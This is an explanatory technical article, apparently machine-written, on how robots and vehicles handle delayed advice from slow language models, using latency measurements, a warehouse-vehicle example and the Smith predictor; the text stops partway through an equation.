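# Delay Compensation and Sensor Override for Slow Language Models in Real-Time Safety Loops

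## A fast sensor loop and a slow language model

Delay compensation is a set of control engineering methods that keep a machine steady and accurate when the measurements or commands that steer it arrive after conditions have changed. Sensor override is a blunter safeguard in which a machine's own sensors replace a commanded action with another, usually a stop. Engineers developed both for numerical signals, such as temperature or distance.

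Some robots and vehicles now also take guidance from language models, which are programs that answer in words and are trained on large amounts of text and often images. An answer can take seconds, which is too slow for braking, so designers pair the model with a sensor loop that runs many times a second. They then have to decide what the machine should do with an answer that describes the world as it was a few seconds ago.

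### Feedback, and what a delay does to it

A person adjusting a shower is part of a feedback loop. The bather feels the water, compares it with a comfortable temperature, turns the knob and feels again. Åström and Murray (2006) treat this cycle of sensing, computing and acting as the central idea of control. Engineers call the physical process being controlled the plant. Here the plant is the mixer, the pipe and the water, and the bather is the controller. A disturbance is a change in the plant or its surroundings that the controller's commands did not cause, such as a drop in cold-water pressure when somebody flushes a toilet. The bather can correct for the drop without knowing its cause, because the water feels hotter.

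The control period is the time between two successive decisions. A bather might decide once a second. For robots that handle objects, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) put the period at roughly 33 milliseconds in *Beyond LLM Serving* and treat it as a recurring deadline. If a computation overruns the deadline, the robot acts on an old observation.

The trouble with showers is the pipe. Peet (2018), in *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, writes the problem down as an equation. Let x be the gap between the water's temperature and the one the bather wants, and suppose the bather turns the knob at a rate proportional to x. If the water responded at once, the gap would follow

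dx/dt = −k · x(t),

where k combines the bather's eagerness with the strength of the knob. The gap then shrinks to nothing for any positive k. But if water takes τ seconds to travel from the knob to the shower head, the equation becomes

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ),

and the gap dies away only while k stays below π/(2τ). Beyond that limit the temperature swings between hot and cold, further each time, and a sufficiently impatient bather gets scalded.

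Suppose the shower water has been too hot and has just cooled to a comfortable temperature. The water now reaching the bather's skin left the knob τ seconds ago, when the bather still felt the heat and was turning the knob hard towards cold. The temperature therefore keeps falling until the water is too cold, and the bather turns the knob hard towards hot. Each correction suits the temperature the bather feels when making it, but by the time it takes effect, the temperature has changed.

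With a two-second pipe the limit on k is about 0.79 per second, and with a five-second pipe it is about 0.31. A longer delay therefore requires gentler corrections, which leave each disturbance in place for longer. Delay compensation aims to avoid this tradeoff. A good thermostat does a little of it. Åström and Murray point out that it switches the heater off before the room reaches the target, because heat already on its way will cover the rest. This kind of anticipation requires some knowledge of how the plant responds, which engineers usually supply as a plant model, a set of equations or a simulation that predicts the response to a command. The Smith predictor, the best-known classical remedy, uses such a model to act as if the feedback delay were absent.

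Filtering sensor signals also adds delay. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes flights of quadrotor drones with damaged propellers. The drones use filters to remove vibration and noise from the sensor signals. Without the filters, the controller would become unstable, but the delay they add also reduces stability.

### Two speeds in one machine

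A language model adds a much longer delay, so designers usually keep it out of the fast cycle. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Leap-VLA* that the meaning of a scene (which objects are there, roughly where, what the task requires) changes about once a second, while a robot arm has to react 20 to 50 times a second. They therefore split the controller in two. A large vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, processes the scene at the slow rate and caches the result. A smaller network reads that result at every step and combines it with fresh camera images.

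*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) applies the same split to humanoid robots. The slow model publishes its latest result, and the fast part reads it without waiting for a new one. The control rate therefore doesn't depend on the model's size, so a designer can install a larger, slower model without slowing the robot's reactions. However, the fast part may be acting on an old result.

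In both of these systems the fast part is a trained network, but it doesn't have to be. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes factory robots with three tiers of sensing. The fastest tier projects a laser stripe and triggers a safety response when an obstacle interrupts it. Only the third tier is meant to identify the obstacle.

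From here on, "fast loop" means the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting that runs many times a second without waiting for the slow language model. "Advice" means any output of the slow language model meant to influence the plant, whether an instruction, plan, approval or limit.

### Why anyone wants the slow part

A laser can stop the vehicle, but a language model that needs seconds to answer is still useful because a distance sensor misses some hazards. Tape across an aisle means that nobody should enter, and a film of spilled solvent is dangerous, but the sensor registers free floor in both cases. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its environment out of a set of bad physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what things are and what they are for. They consider it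 infeasible to list all the semantic rules in advance.

*LogiScope-VQA* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can spot violations of warehouse regulations. Its hazards include smoke, work on a ladder without a helmet, and anyone's presence after the night lockdown. A person's outline is the same at midnight as at noon, so the outline alone can't show whether someone is violating the lockdown. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle with clear lanes beside it. Waymo's cars combine a fast encoder for camera, lidar and radar with a slower vision-language model, and the slower model can contribute the signal to turn around.

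*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of what the slow model adds. Its system, CORE, prompts a vision-language model with camera images to write rules in a fixed format, for example that the area around a wet-floor sign is unsafe. A second model finds the sign in the image, and depth measurements place it on a map of the floor. A filter running every 0.1 seconds changes the robot's commands only as much as needed to keep the robot out of the unsafe area.

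The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street, with goals placed so that the robot's ordinary controller would drive it past a line of cones, too close to a forklift or onto the wrong surface. CORE prevented the violation in 93.3% of 30 such runs, while a filter that only avoids obstacles prevented none. That comparison is less informative than it may seem, because the researchers chose scenarios in which avoiding obstacles would not be enough. A more informative comparison is with a version that had a language model write its safety rules before the robot set off, which prevented 16.6% of violations. The benefit came from looking at the actual scene, which is also the slow part. CORE rarely stopped the robot needlessly, completing 96.6% of the harmless tasks. On a real four-legged robot, it prevented 86.6% of violations, while obstacle avoidance again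 prevented none.

In some of CORE's few failures, the model missed a rule at the critical moment and produced it shortly afterwards, when the robot had already made a mistake. The filter's guarantee also assumes that the system recognises each unsafe region before the robot enters it. A slow model can meet that condition only if the robot moves slowly or sees far enough ahead.

Sinha and colleagues note that semantic violations tend to take longer to cause harm than physical ones, which works in the slow model's favour. For example, a robot that leaves a blanket on a heater has some time to remove it, unlike a vehicle about to hit someone.

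### A warehouse vehicle

The example used throughout is a warehouse vehicle that drives at 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) and brakes at 2 m/s². Its laser scanner delivers 20 scans a second, so its fast loop has a control period of 0.05 seconds. The brakes begin to slow the vehicle 0.1 seconds after a scan shows an obstacle. The vehicle also receives advice from a vision-language model, and that advice is 5 seconds old when the vehicle acts on it.

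With the fast loop alone, the vehicle travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m before braking starts and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m while braking, so it needs 1.2 m to stop. If an obstacle appears just after a scan, the sensor doesn't detect it until the next one, which can add another 0.1 m. While the language model produces its advice, the vehicle travels 10 m, more than eight times its stopping distance, and the fast loop makes 100 decisions.

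The assumption about the scanner is slightly generous. The safety laser in *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021), an industrial case study, supplied data at only 12.5 Hz and had to sit close to the ground, where objects often blocked its view. The mounting matters more here than the rate, because a flat beam a few centimetres above the floor passes over tape and puddles however fast it scans.

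Suppose the camera image shows a chemical spill 8 m ahead. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be 2 m past the spill's near edge by the time it acts on the warning. To stop in time, the vehicle needs the spill to be about 11 m away in the image. Speed and delay also affect CORE's guarantee, which depends on how many observations the robot gets while crossing its initial safe radius. Ravichandran and colleagues calculated the guarantee for a radius of 4 m and a model that takes about 4 seconds to answer. At 2 m/s, the warehouse vehicle crosses 4 m in 2 seconds, before such a model has given its first answer.

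### Latency and the age of advice

The relevant delay for the vehicle is the age of the advice, which is the time from the measurement the advice is based on to the moment the vehicle acts on it. This differs from the model's latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the output. The timeline below shows an illustrative split of the 5 seconds and assumes that the camera takes the next image only once the first advice has taken effect.

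| Time | Event | Distance travelled | Age of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The camera captures an image | 0 m | 0 s |
| 0.3 s | The request leaves for the model | 0.6 m | 0.3 s |
| 4.8 s | The output arrives, after a latency of 4.5 s | 9.6 m | 4.8 s |
| 5.0 s | The fast loop first acts on the advice | 10 m | 5.0 s |
| Just before 10 s | The same advice is still in force | 20 m | Almost 10 s |

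The age of an answer has to be counted from the moment the camera captures the image, because the answer can't reflect anything that happens later. A forklift that pulls into the aisle 0.1 seconds after capture is missing from the image, even though the vehicle has not yet sent the request. Counting only latency would leave out half a second here, or a metre of travel. *Age of Information*, a survey of work on the timeliness of data by Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), defines age as the present time minus the timestamp of the freshest update received. Jung and colleagues measure age similarly for robots, subtracting the moment of capture from the moment of execution. Yang and colleagues count from the last refresh of the cache, which gives the same age only if each refresh is timestamped with the capture time of its camera image.

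A design that doesn't account for the age of sensor data can fail in odd ways. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a car park. In an early version, the model drew a path on the image it had seen. During one test, the car rolled 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a good turn because the car was no longer near the start of the path. In the final version, every reply to the model includes the image's age.

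Advice keeps ageing while the vehicle relies on it (last row of the table). With one request at a time, its age climbs from 5 seconds to almost 10 before dropping back to 5, and averages 7.5. Sending a new image every second, with several requests under way at once, would keep the age between 5 and 6 seconds. Overlapping requests could not bring it below 5 seconds, and they help only if the model can keep up. Yates and colleagues show that a source sending updates as fast as possible can create a backlog that makes the information older when it arrives.

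Advice is stale when it was right for the situation measured but is no longer right when used. Some advice stays right much longer than other advice. "This aisle is taped off" may hold for a whole shift, while "this aisle is clear" can fail within a second. A clock can't detect staleness because it measures only age, and staleness depends on what has happened since the measurement.

### The question

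Part of the vehicle's problem is the same as the shower's. If the model's advice is "steer left, you are drifting right" and it arrives 5 seconds late, the vehicle will weave unless it corrects very gently. But much of the advice is more like "do not enter, chemical spill". An engineer with a plant model can calculate what an old temperature reading has probably become, because the reading has a size and a direction, but there is no such calculation for a warning like this.

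Some classical remedies for delay, such as the Smith predictor, rely heavily on a model of the plant, meaning the system being controlled. No such model exists for a vehicle in a warehouse where people change their minds and pallets fall over, and even the vehicle's own braking varies with its load and the state of the floor. Other remedies require less of the late signal. One is to switch to a fallback controller, a simple one that engineers have checked in advance, when the main controller cannot be trusted. Which of these remedies still work when the late signal is language and there is no plant model, and when should the vehicle's scanner overrule the language model's advice?

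## How late language-model outputs arrive and what the delay costs

The warehouse vehicle's 5-second delay is an assumption, but it is well within the range of measured response times. Small networks that output steering commands respond in under a tenth of a second, while a large general-purpose model sometimes takes more than two minutes. Most of that difference comes from the time spent generating the answer.

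### Where the time goes

Delays outside the model are easiest to see when the model is tiny. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) gives timings for a miniature car that a small neural network steers around a printed street plan. The median time from image capture to motor command was 59.5 milliseconds (ms). Sending the image from the camera to the computer took 27 ms and varied little. The image then typically waited in a queue for 13 ms, or about 75 ms in the slowest cases, before the network processed it in 2.5 ms.

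A language model first reads its prompt, which contains the instructions, images and any earlier conversation, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Jung and colleagues timed OpenVLA, a model that writes robot movements as tokens, on a desktop graphics card. It took 16 ms to encode the image, 43.5 ms to read the prompt and 140.9 ms to generate six further tokens, or about 23 ms per token. The driving model in *AUGUstus* (2026) takes about 4.5 seconds to write a 166-token explanation, or 27 ms per token. At that rate, it can write about 185 tokens in 5 seconds, which is a short paragraph, including any reasoning it writes before its answer.

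Language models take longer to process longer prompts. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a driving model that re-encodes its whole history at every step takes 59 ms with 10 past images and 169 ms with 100. Prompts also tend to grow during a job. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested language models directing a humanoid robot over sessions of 100 commands. The models kept no memory between calls, so the software sent the whole conversation again with every command unless it trimmed the older parts. When the provider rejected a request for exceeding a rate limit, the software retried up to ten times, with increasing pauses between attempts.

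The network also adds delay. In *VLALagBench* (2026), Wen, Xu and colleagues allow about 5 ms for a fast local wireless link, 25 ms for 5G and 200 ms for a slow cloud region. The software then has to parse and check the answer, which is quick unless the check fails and the model has to try again.

The machine also takes time to respond, which adds to the age of the advice. In DrivingBench, where Ramabadran and colleagues let general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla, the steering wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a commanded change while the car was rolling, and 4.0 seconds from a standstill.

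Capture and image encoding take nearly the same time on every call, but the other stages vary. Reading time depends on the length of the prompt, and queueing and network time depend on other traffic. Generation time depends on the length of the output, which isn't available to the fast loop in advance, and on how busy the provider is. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 18 and 26 tokens per second on the same cloud service.

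### Why the slowest calls matter more than the median

The best record of this variation is in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). They had Astra control simulated robot arms and timed 3,927 of its answers to camera images. The median response time was 15.4 seconds and the mean was 22.8. One in ten answers took more than 46.3 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 110.7. These figures exclude failed requests, so a real robot would sometimes wait longer.

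A safety margin based on the median is too small for half of all calls. If the warehouse vehicle sent this model one request after another, it would complete about 158 calls an hour, and roughly one of them would take over two minutes, long enough for the vehicle to travel 240 m. The slowest tenth of calls last at least 46.3 seconds each, so they take up at least a fifth of the driving time. If the model writes more when a scene is confusing, as seems likely, the longest waits will also tend to come when the vehicle most needs advice.

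An average step time can hide these slow calls. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a simulated driving system whose fast part takes about 9 ms per step. About once every 100 steps, it also calls a vision-language model, which takes 2,975 ms. Spread over 100 steps, the call adds only about 30 ms to each, and the paper gives the total as 38.81 ms per step, or roughly 25 decisions a second. That average describes the computing load well enough but not the delay, since nearly every step takes about 9 ms and about one in a hundred takes 3 seconds.

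For some purposes, the typical delay matters most. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) simulates a cloud server that sends short sequences of movements to several robots. The amount of work completed fell as the median network delay rose from 25 to 500 ms, but random variation around the median made almost no difference. A robot that runs out of movements can wait and make up the time later, but a vehicle can't make up for stopping too late.

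For faster models, designers can allow for the worst case. Jung and colleagues set each robot's pace by the slowest round trip in an episode, plus a 50% reserve. Their slowest round trips ranged from 127 ms to 2.6 seconds, depending on the model and the hardware. Applying the same reserve to Astra's slowest one in a hundred answers would mean planning for a 166-second delay. With a model that slow, the designer has to decide what the vehicle does when no answer has arrived.

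### Driving a car with seconds of delay

DrivingBench gives the most direct evidence on delays of several seconds, because the car could keep rolling while the model was working. The course was a 127 m corridor of cones in an empty car park, with one left turn, two right turns and a finishing zone. The models received camera images and chose a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 m/s and a duration for each command. A person in the driver's seat braked when the car left the course. Each of the four models had up to three attempts within one conversation. Astra finished on its second, so there were 11 attempts.

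| Model | Median time to a motion command | Share of the course completed, by attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 49%, 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 8%, 11%, 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 9%, 10%, 45% |

Astra reached the finishing zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, on a course that a person could drive in well under a minute. The car moved a median of about 4 m between the capture of the last image Astra had seen and the acceptance of Astra's next command.

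Delay doesn't explain how far each model got. Sol responded almost as quickly as Astra but never got past the first corner, while Fable, the slowest to respond, got the second furthest. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first corner because the model misread the cone boundary, for example by mistaking the left edge of the lane for the right.

Delay mattered more in the attempts that got further. On its first run, Astra ordered a full right turn too late, when the car no longer had room for it. Fable's best attempt ended with a turn that was too gentle, ordered 20 seconds after its last image. Grok sent one command 17 seconds after its last image, when the car had rolled 7.4 m. However, Fable once acted on an image 55 seconds old without much harm, because the car had moved only 2.1 m. In an empty car park, only the car's own motion makes an image out of date, so DrivingBench can't measure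 the effect of delay when other things move too.

Astra's successful attempt suggests that driving more slowly is a simple remedy for delay, because halving the speed halves the distance covered during the delay. After the first failure, Astra proposed shorter, slower movements near bends. It then drove at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, where it had previously ordered up to 1.5 m/s, and requested 33 observations instead of 13.

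Ramabadran and colleagues' early design rejected good paths once the car had moved on, so they shifted the start of each path to the car's current position. This stopped the rejections but only hid the delay. If the car rolls 2 m during planning, a turn planned to begin at a certain cone begins 2 m past it, and the model doesn't have the information to identify the cause.

The final design makes no such correction. Each command replaces the previous one as soon as the software accepts it, and the car brakes when a command's duration runs out. A slow answer therefore leaves the car stationary, which is safer and easier to notice. However, the Corolla steers sluggishly from rest, and of 32 commands for a large steering change, 26 came after the previous command had expired and the car had braked. In Fable's best attempt, the car was moving only 27% of the time.

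The experiment was small. Each model had only one conversation, so its attempts were not independent, and each ran inside agent software that added its own delay. The scores also depend heavily on how far the car was allowed to stray from the centre line. The researchers counted progress while the car was within 4 m of the line, and a 3 m limit would cut Astra's first score from 49% to 17%. They also did not run a controlled comparison of the interface designs. The runs are therefore better evidence of how delay causes mistakes than of which model drives best.

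DrivingBench also had no run without delay for comparison. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison in simulation, using 60 robot tasks with time limits, such as pressing an emergency stop within 3 seconds of a fault warning. They ran each task ten times with the simulation paused while the model computed and ten times with it running. Astra's success rate fell from 19.0% to 3.0%, and that of Claude Opus 5.5 from 13.7% to 1.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell only from 18.2% to 8.2%, largely because it needed a median of three calls per successful run, against Astra's six. People operating the same robot remotely succeeded within the time limits in 96% of runs, far more often than the models did even with the simulation paused, so removing the delay would solve only part of the problem.

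### What a tenth of a second costs a robot arm

Most research on delay in robots concerns much shorter delays. It uses vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction but output short sequences of movements instead of words. The robot carries out the first few movements in each sequence before switching to the next sequence.

Wen and colleagues tested three such models (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2) on a simulated arm. The arm had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet or open the cabinet's drawer. The researchers moved the targets at 0.001 to 0.2 m/s, added delays of 0 to 250 ms, and ran each combination 200 times.

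With the target moving at 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay cut π0.5's success rate at setting the bowl down from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking the bowl up fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target barely moved, even a 200 ms delay lowered success by no more than a few percentage points.

Wen and colleagues identify two problems caused by delay. The first is that the arm acts on an old image. In 200 ms, a plate moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm, which is serious when a bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre but matters less for a basket 12.2 cm wide. The second is that, in the usual synchronous mode, the arm stands still while the model computes. With a 200 ms delay, these pauses lowered the arm's average speed towards the basket by 34%, and the arm fell behind.

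To separate the effect of pauses from that of old images, the researchers let the arm continue its earlier movements while the model computed the next ones. In the version they call lazy, the arm doesn't pause, but the images are as old on average as in synchronous mode. At 0.1 m/s and 200 ms, this raised π0.5's success rate with the basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, so most of the loss under those conditions came from pausing.

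The average age of the image follows from simple counting. Let L be the delay and H the number of movements the robot carries out from each output, both in control periods. In synchronous mode the first movement begins L periods after the image, the next at L + 1, and the last at L + H − 1. The average age is therefore

(H − 1)/2 + L.

The lazy mode gives the same result. In a third mode, called continuous, the software requests a new output as soon as the previous one arrives. A fresh output then replaces the old one every L periods, so H equals L and the average age becomes

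(L − 1)/2 + L = (3L − 1)/2.

The simulated arm had a control period of 50 ms and carried out five movements per output. At a delay of 100 ms, L is 2 and the average age is 4 periods (200 ms) in the synchronous and lazy modes and 2.5 periods (125 ms) in the continuous mode. At a delay of 250 ms, the average age is 7 periods in all three modes, so continuous requests no longer have an advantage. The warehouse vehicle has the same control period, so its 5-second delay makes L equal to 100. If it sends one request after another, the formula gives 149.5 periods, which matches the average age of 7.5 seconds calculated earlier.

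Delay also turned out to affect success much as a faster target would. For each model and task, Wen and colleagues multiply the target's speed by a factor

λ = 1 + a · (s − s₀)/s₀ + b · I/H,

where s is the average age of the image, s₀ is that age without any delay, and I is the number of periods the arm stands still per output. The fitted numbers a and b show how much stale images and pauses matter. For π0.5 setting down a bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A synchronous delay of 100 ms doubles the average age from 2 periods to 4 and adds 2 idle periods for every 5 movements, so λ is 1 + 0.33 + 0.13 = 1.46. In other words, a plate moving at 0.1 m/s becomes as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s without delay. For opening the drawer, a is close to zero and b is 1.41, so nearly all the harm comes from pausing.

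For π0.5, the formula's predictions for delays left out of the fit were typically off by 5.7 percentage points. The formula fits GR00T poorly, and some fitted values imply that delay helps. A test of MolmoAct2 on a real arm agreed with the main finding but used only five runs per setting. The arm never failed with stationary targets, but when the delay rose from 267 to 467 ms, successful pick-ups of a small moving bag fell from three in five to none.

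### From milliseconds to seconds

The formulas for average age hold for any delay because they depend only on the number of control periods, but the success rates don't carry over to longer delays. The plate moves only a few centimetres along the same path in 250 ms, so the advice is slightly off target, whereas a person can walk into the aisle in 5 seconds, and the advice may then be entirely wrong.

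*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a real robot arm placed a toy bear in a box while the large part of its model ran on a separate computer. The researchers moved the target by up to 10 cm during the reach. Without added delay, both methods they compared succeeded in nine of ten trials. With one second added to the round trip, VLASH, which corrects for delay by estimating where the robot will be, failed all ten. The other method, which processes fresh images and generates movements beside the robot, succeeded in seven. With delays of about a second, a fast part with its own current images can make up for much of the delay in the slow part.

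### Whether faster models solve the problem

As models get faster, the delay may become too small to matter, and there is good evidence that this can happen for driving. In *RT-VLA*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used distillation to train a small model to imitate a larger one, SimLingo. SimLingo takes 1,544 ms per camera image and scores 85.07 on a simulated driving test, while the small model takes 34 ms and scores 85.19. At the warehouse vehicle's speed, this reduction in delay would cut the distance travelled per answer from 3.1 m to 7 cm.

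The small model takes 34 ms only with language switched off, and 196 ms with it on. SimLingo also has a version without language, which takes 41 ms and scores 85.94, slightly better than either. Most of the reduction from 1,544 to 34 ms therefore comes from leaving out language, and comparatively little from distillation.

RT-VLA can still produce explanations of similar quality to SimLingo's (50.9 against 51.8 in the researchers' scoring), but it writes them afterwards, from recorded images. In one example, the comments describe how the car slowed behind another vehicle, failed to stop in time and hit it. Such comments may help an engineer find the fault, but they come too late to serve as advice. *AUGUstus* similarly switches off the 4.5-second explanation so that the car can drive on a 74 ms path.

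This may be a good tradeoff for ordinary traffic, since language did not improve SimLingo's driving score. It is a worse one for the warehouse vehicle, whose language model is there to recognise hazards that nobody listed in advance.

*FlashDrive* (2026) cuts the delay of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, from 717 to 151 ms while keeping its reasoning and almost all of its accuracy. It avoids repeating work on overlapping video frames and makes use of how predictable much of the reasoning text is. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s would travel only 0.3 m in 151 ms. If a specialised model like this covers the hazards that matter, late advice becomes much less of a problem.

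General-purpose models are further from being fast enough. Zhao and colleagues reran their tasks with Astra at assumed writing speeds from 35 to 3,000 tokens per second, counting only the time spent writing. Its success rate rose from 5.7% to 18.0%, close to the 19.0% it reached with the world paused. Most of the gain came below 1,000 tokens per second, but 1,000 is nearly 40 times the faster speed they measured in practice. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, stayed near zero at every speed because it could rarely do the tasks even with unlimited time.

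Faster text generation also doesn't shorten network delays, queues or retries, so some calls will still be slow. Designers may also use the extra speed for longer reasoning. A model that generates text three times as fast can either produce the same output in a third of the time or do three times as much reasoning in the same time. Astra took a median of 4.9 seconds per command in DrivingBench at a medium reasoning setting, and 15.4 seconds per answer in the robot-arm experiments at a very high one, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

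## How a Smith predictor takes a delay out of a feedback loop

Even with faster models, the fast loop has to cope with old information. The bather in the shower could do so only by correcting gently. In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller that can correct strongly despite a long delay, provided it has a model of the plant. The textbook chapter *Predictive Control* (Åström and Hägglund, 2006) shows that this controller can greatly improve a plant's response to a new target but can be very sensitive to errors in its model of the plant.

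### Three signals

A Smith predictor consists of an ordinary controller, K, and a model of the plant. Every command goes to both the real plant and the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) uses y for the plant's measured output, yₙ for the model's output with the delay included, and y₀ for the model's output without the delay. So yₙ predicts the current sensor reading, and y₀ predicts the reading one delay from now, based on the commands sent so far.

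An ordinary controller acts on y. In a Smith predictor, K acts on

y − yₙ + y₀.

If the model is right and nothing disturbs the plant, y and yₙ cancel, and K acts on y₀ alone, which has no delay. A disturbance makes y differ from yₙ, and K then acts on y₀ plus the difference y − yₙ.

Suppose a careful bather wants water at 38 °C, the water takes 5 seconds to travel through the pipe, and the bather knows exactly how much each turn of the knob changes the temperature of the water entering it. The table shows how the signals change, in degrees.

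| Time | Event | y | yₙ | y₀ | y − yₙ + y₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The water is too hot | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Just after 0 s | The bather turns the knob down by 7 degrees | 45 | 45 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 s | The cooler water arrives | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 10 s | Hotter water arrives after a drop in cold-water pressure | 41 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Just after 10 s | The bather turns the knob down by 3 degrees | 41 | 38 | 35 | 38 |
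| 15 s | The corrected water arrives | 38 | 35 | 35 | 38 |

Just after 0 s, the water on the bather's skin is still 45 °C, but the last column already shows 38 °C, so the bather stops turning the knob. Without the model, the bather would keep turning for 5 seconds and then get cold. As Åström and Hägglund put it, the predictor subtracts the effects of past commands that have not yet reached the output.

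The model doesn't include the pressure drop, so the drop appears as a gap of 3 degrees between y and yₙ. The bather corrects for it once and waits again, but the water stays 3 degrees too hot until 15 s because the correction also has to travel through the pipe.

### Transfer functions

Real plants usually respond gradually, which makes such tables hard to fill in by hand, so engineers use transfer functions instead. A transfer function is a formula in a variable s that gives the ratio of a system's output to its input, and it turns differential equations into algebra. When one system feeds another, their transfer functions multiply. Capital letters stand for signals in this form, so Y corresponds to y.

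A delay of ℓ seconds has the transfer function e^(−ℓs). A plant whose output approaches its final value gradually has the transfer function g/(Ts + 1). If the plant's input rises by one unit, its output eventually rises by g units. The time constant T is the number of seconds the output takes to cover the first 63% of that rise.

Engineers find how a system responds to a steady oscillation of ω radians per second by replacing s with jω, where j is the square root of −1. The size of the resulting number is the factor by which the system scales the oscillation. For a pure delay, that factor is 1 at every frequency, because a delay shifts an oscillation in time without changing its height.

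The denominator of a loop's transfer function determines whether the loop is stable. A disturbed loop settles only if every value of s that makes the denominator zero has a negative real part.

### The loop with a perfect model

Let R be the target and G the plant without its delay, so that the plant's output is Y = G·e^(−ℓs)·U, where U is the command. An ordinary controller computes U = K(R − Y). Combining the two equations gives

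Y/R = KG·e^(−ℓs) / (1 + KG·e^(−ℓs)).

The delay appears in the denominator, which is how a long pipe can make an impatient bather's shower unstable.

In a Smith predictor, the command is U = K(R − Y + Yₙ − Y₀). With a perfect model and no disturbance, Y equals Yₙ, which leaves U = K(R − Y₀). Since Y₀ is GU, the command works out as U = K/(1 + KG)·R. Sending it through the plant gives

Y/R = KG/(1 + KG) · e^(−ℓs).

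The denominator no longer contains the delay, so an engineer can design K as if the plant had none and make it as strong as the delay-free plant allows. The delay remains as the factor e^(−ℓs), so the output follows each change of target as it would without a delay, but ℓ seconds later. Åström and Hägglund simulated a plant with a time constant of 1 second and delays of 1 and 8 seconds. The response to a new target had the same shape in both cases but started later with the longer delay.

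### A tank with a 94-second delay

A standard teaching example, MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time*, uses the plant

5.6·e^(−93.9s) / (40.2s + 1).

*Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (Gumussoy and Gahinet, 2020) describes a chemical tank in which a one-unit change in the command has no effect on the output for 93.9 seconds. The output then gradually moves by 5.6 units, with a time constant of 40.2 seconds.

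The baseline for comparison is proportional-integral (PI) control, the usual method in industry. A PI controller adds a correction proportional to the present error and another proportional to the error accumulated so far. Its transfer function is Kp·(1 + 1/(Tᵢs)), where Kp sets the overall strength and Tᵢ sets how slowly the accumulated part builds up. With MathWorks' tuning of Kp = 0.0501 and Tᵢ = 47.3, the tank took about 600 seconds to settle after a change of target. A stronger controller responds faster but overshoots more, and at about 2.8 times this strength the loop becomes unstable.

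For the Smith predictor, MathWorks used a PI controller with Kp = 0.574 and Tᵢ = 40.2, which is more than 11 times as strong. Because Tᵢ matches the plant's time constant, the product of controller and plant simplifies to KG = 0.08/s, and the loop's response becomes

Y/R = e^(−93.9s) / (12.5s + 1).

After the target changes, the output doesn't move for 93.9 seconds. It then covers 98% of the distance to the new target in another 49 seconds without overshooting, so it settles in about 143 seconds.

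Without the predictor, the same controller and plant would follow the shower equation with k = 0.08 and a delay of 93.9 seconds. The limit on k at that delay is 0.0167, so the controller would be almost five times too strong.

These results assume that the model matches the tank exactly. MathWorks also tested two altered tanks without changing the model. One had a gain of 5 (instead of 5.6), a time constant of 38 seconds and a delay of 90 seconds. The other had a gain of 6, a time constant of 42 seconds and a delay of 100 seconds. Both the PI controller and the predictor were sensitive to these changes. Gumussoy and Gahinet ran the same test with a slightly weaker controller in the predictor and a different PI controller for comparison. They found only slight degradation, and the predictor still did better than the PI controller. The changes to the tank were modest, at most 11% in gain and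 7% in delay.

MathWorks made the predictor's responses more consistent by passing the difference y − yₙ through a slower filter, which smooths out rapid changes before they reach K. This slowed the normal response slightly.

### A disturbance goes uncorrected for the whole delay

So far the only thing to change has been the target. Now suppose the target is constant and a disturbance, D, adds to the plant's output. With a perfect model, y − yₙ is exactly the disturbance, so K acts on Y₀ + D and the command becomes U = −K/(1 + KG)·D. The output is the disturbance plus the effect of that command:

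Y/D = 1 − KG/(1 + KG) · e^(−ℓs).

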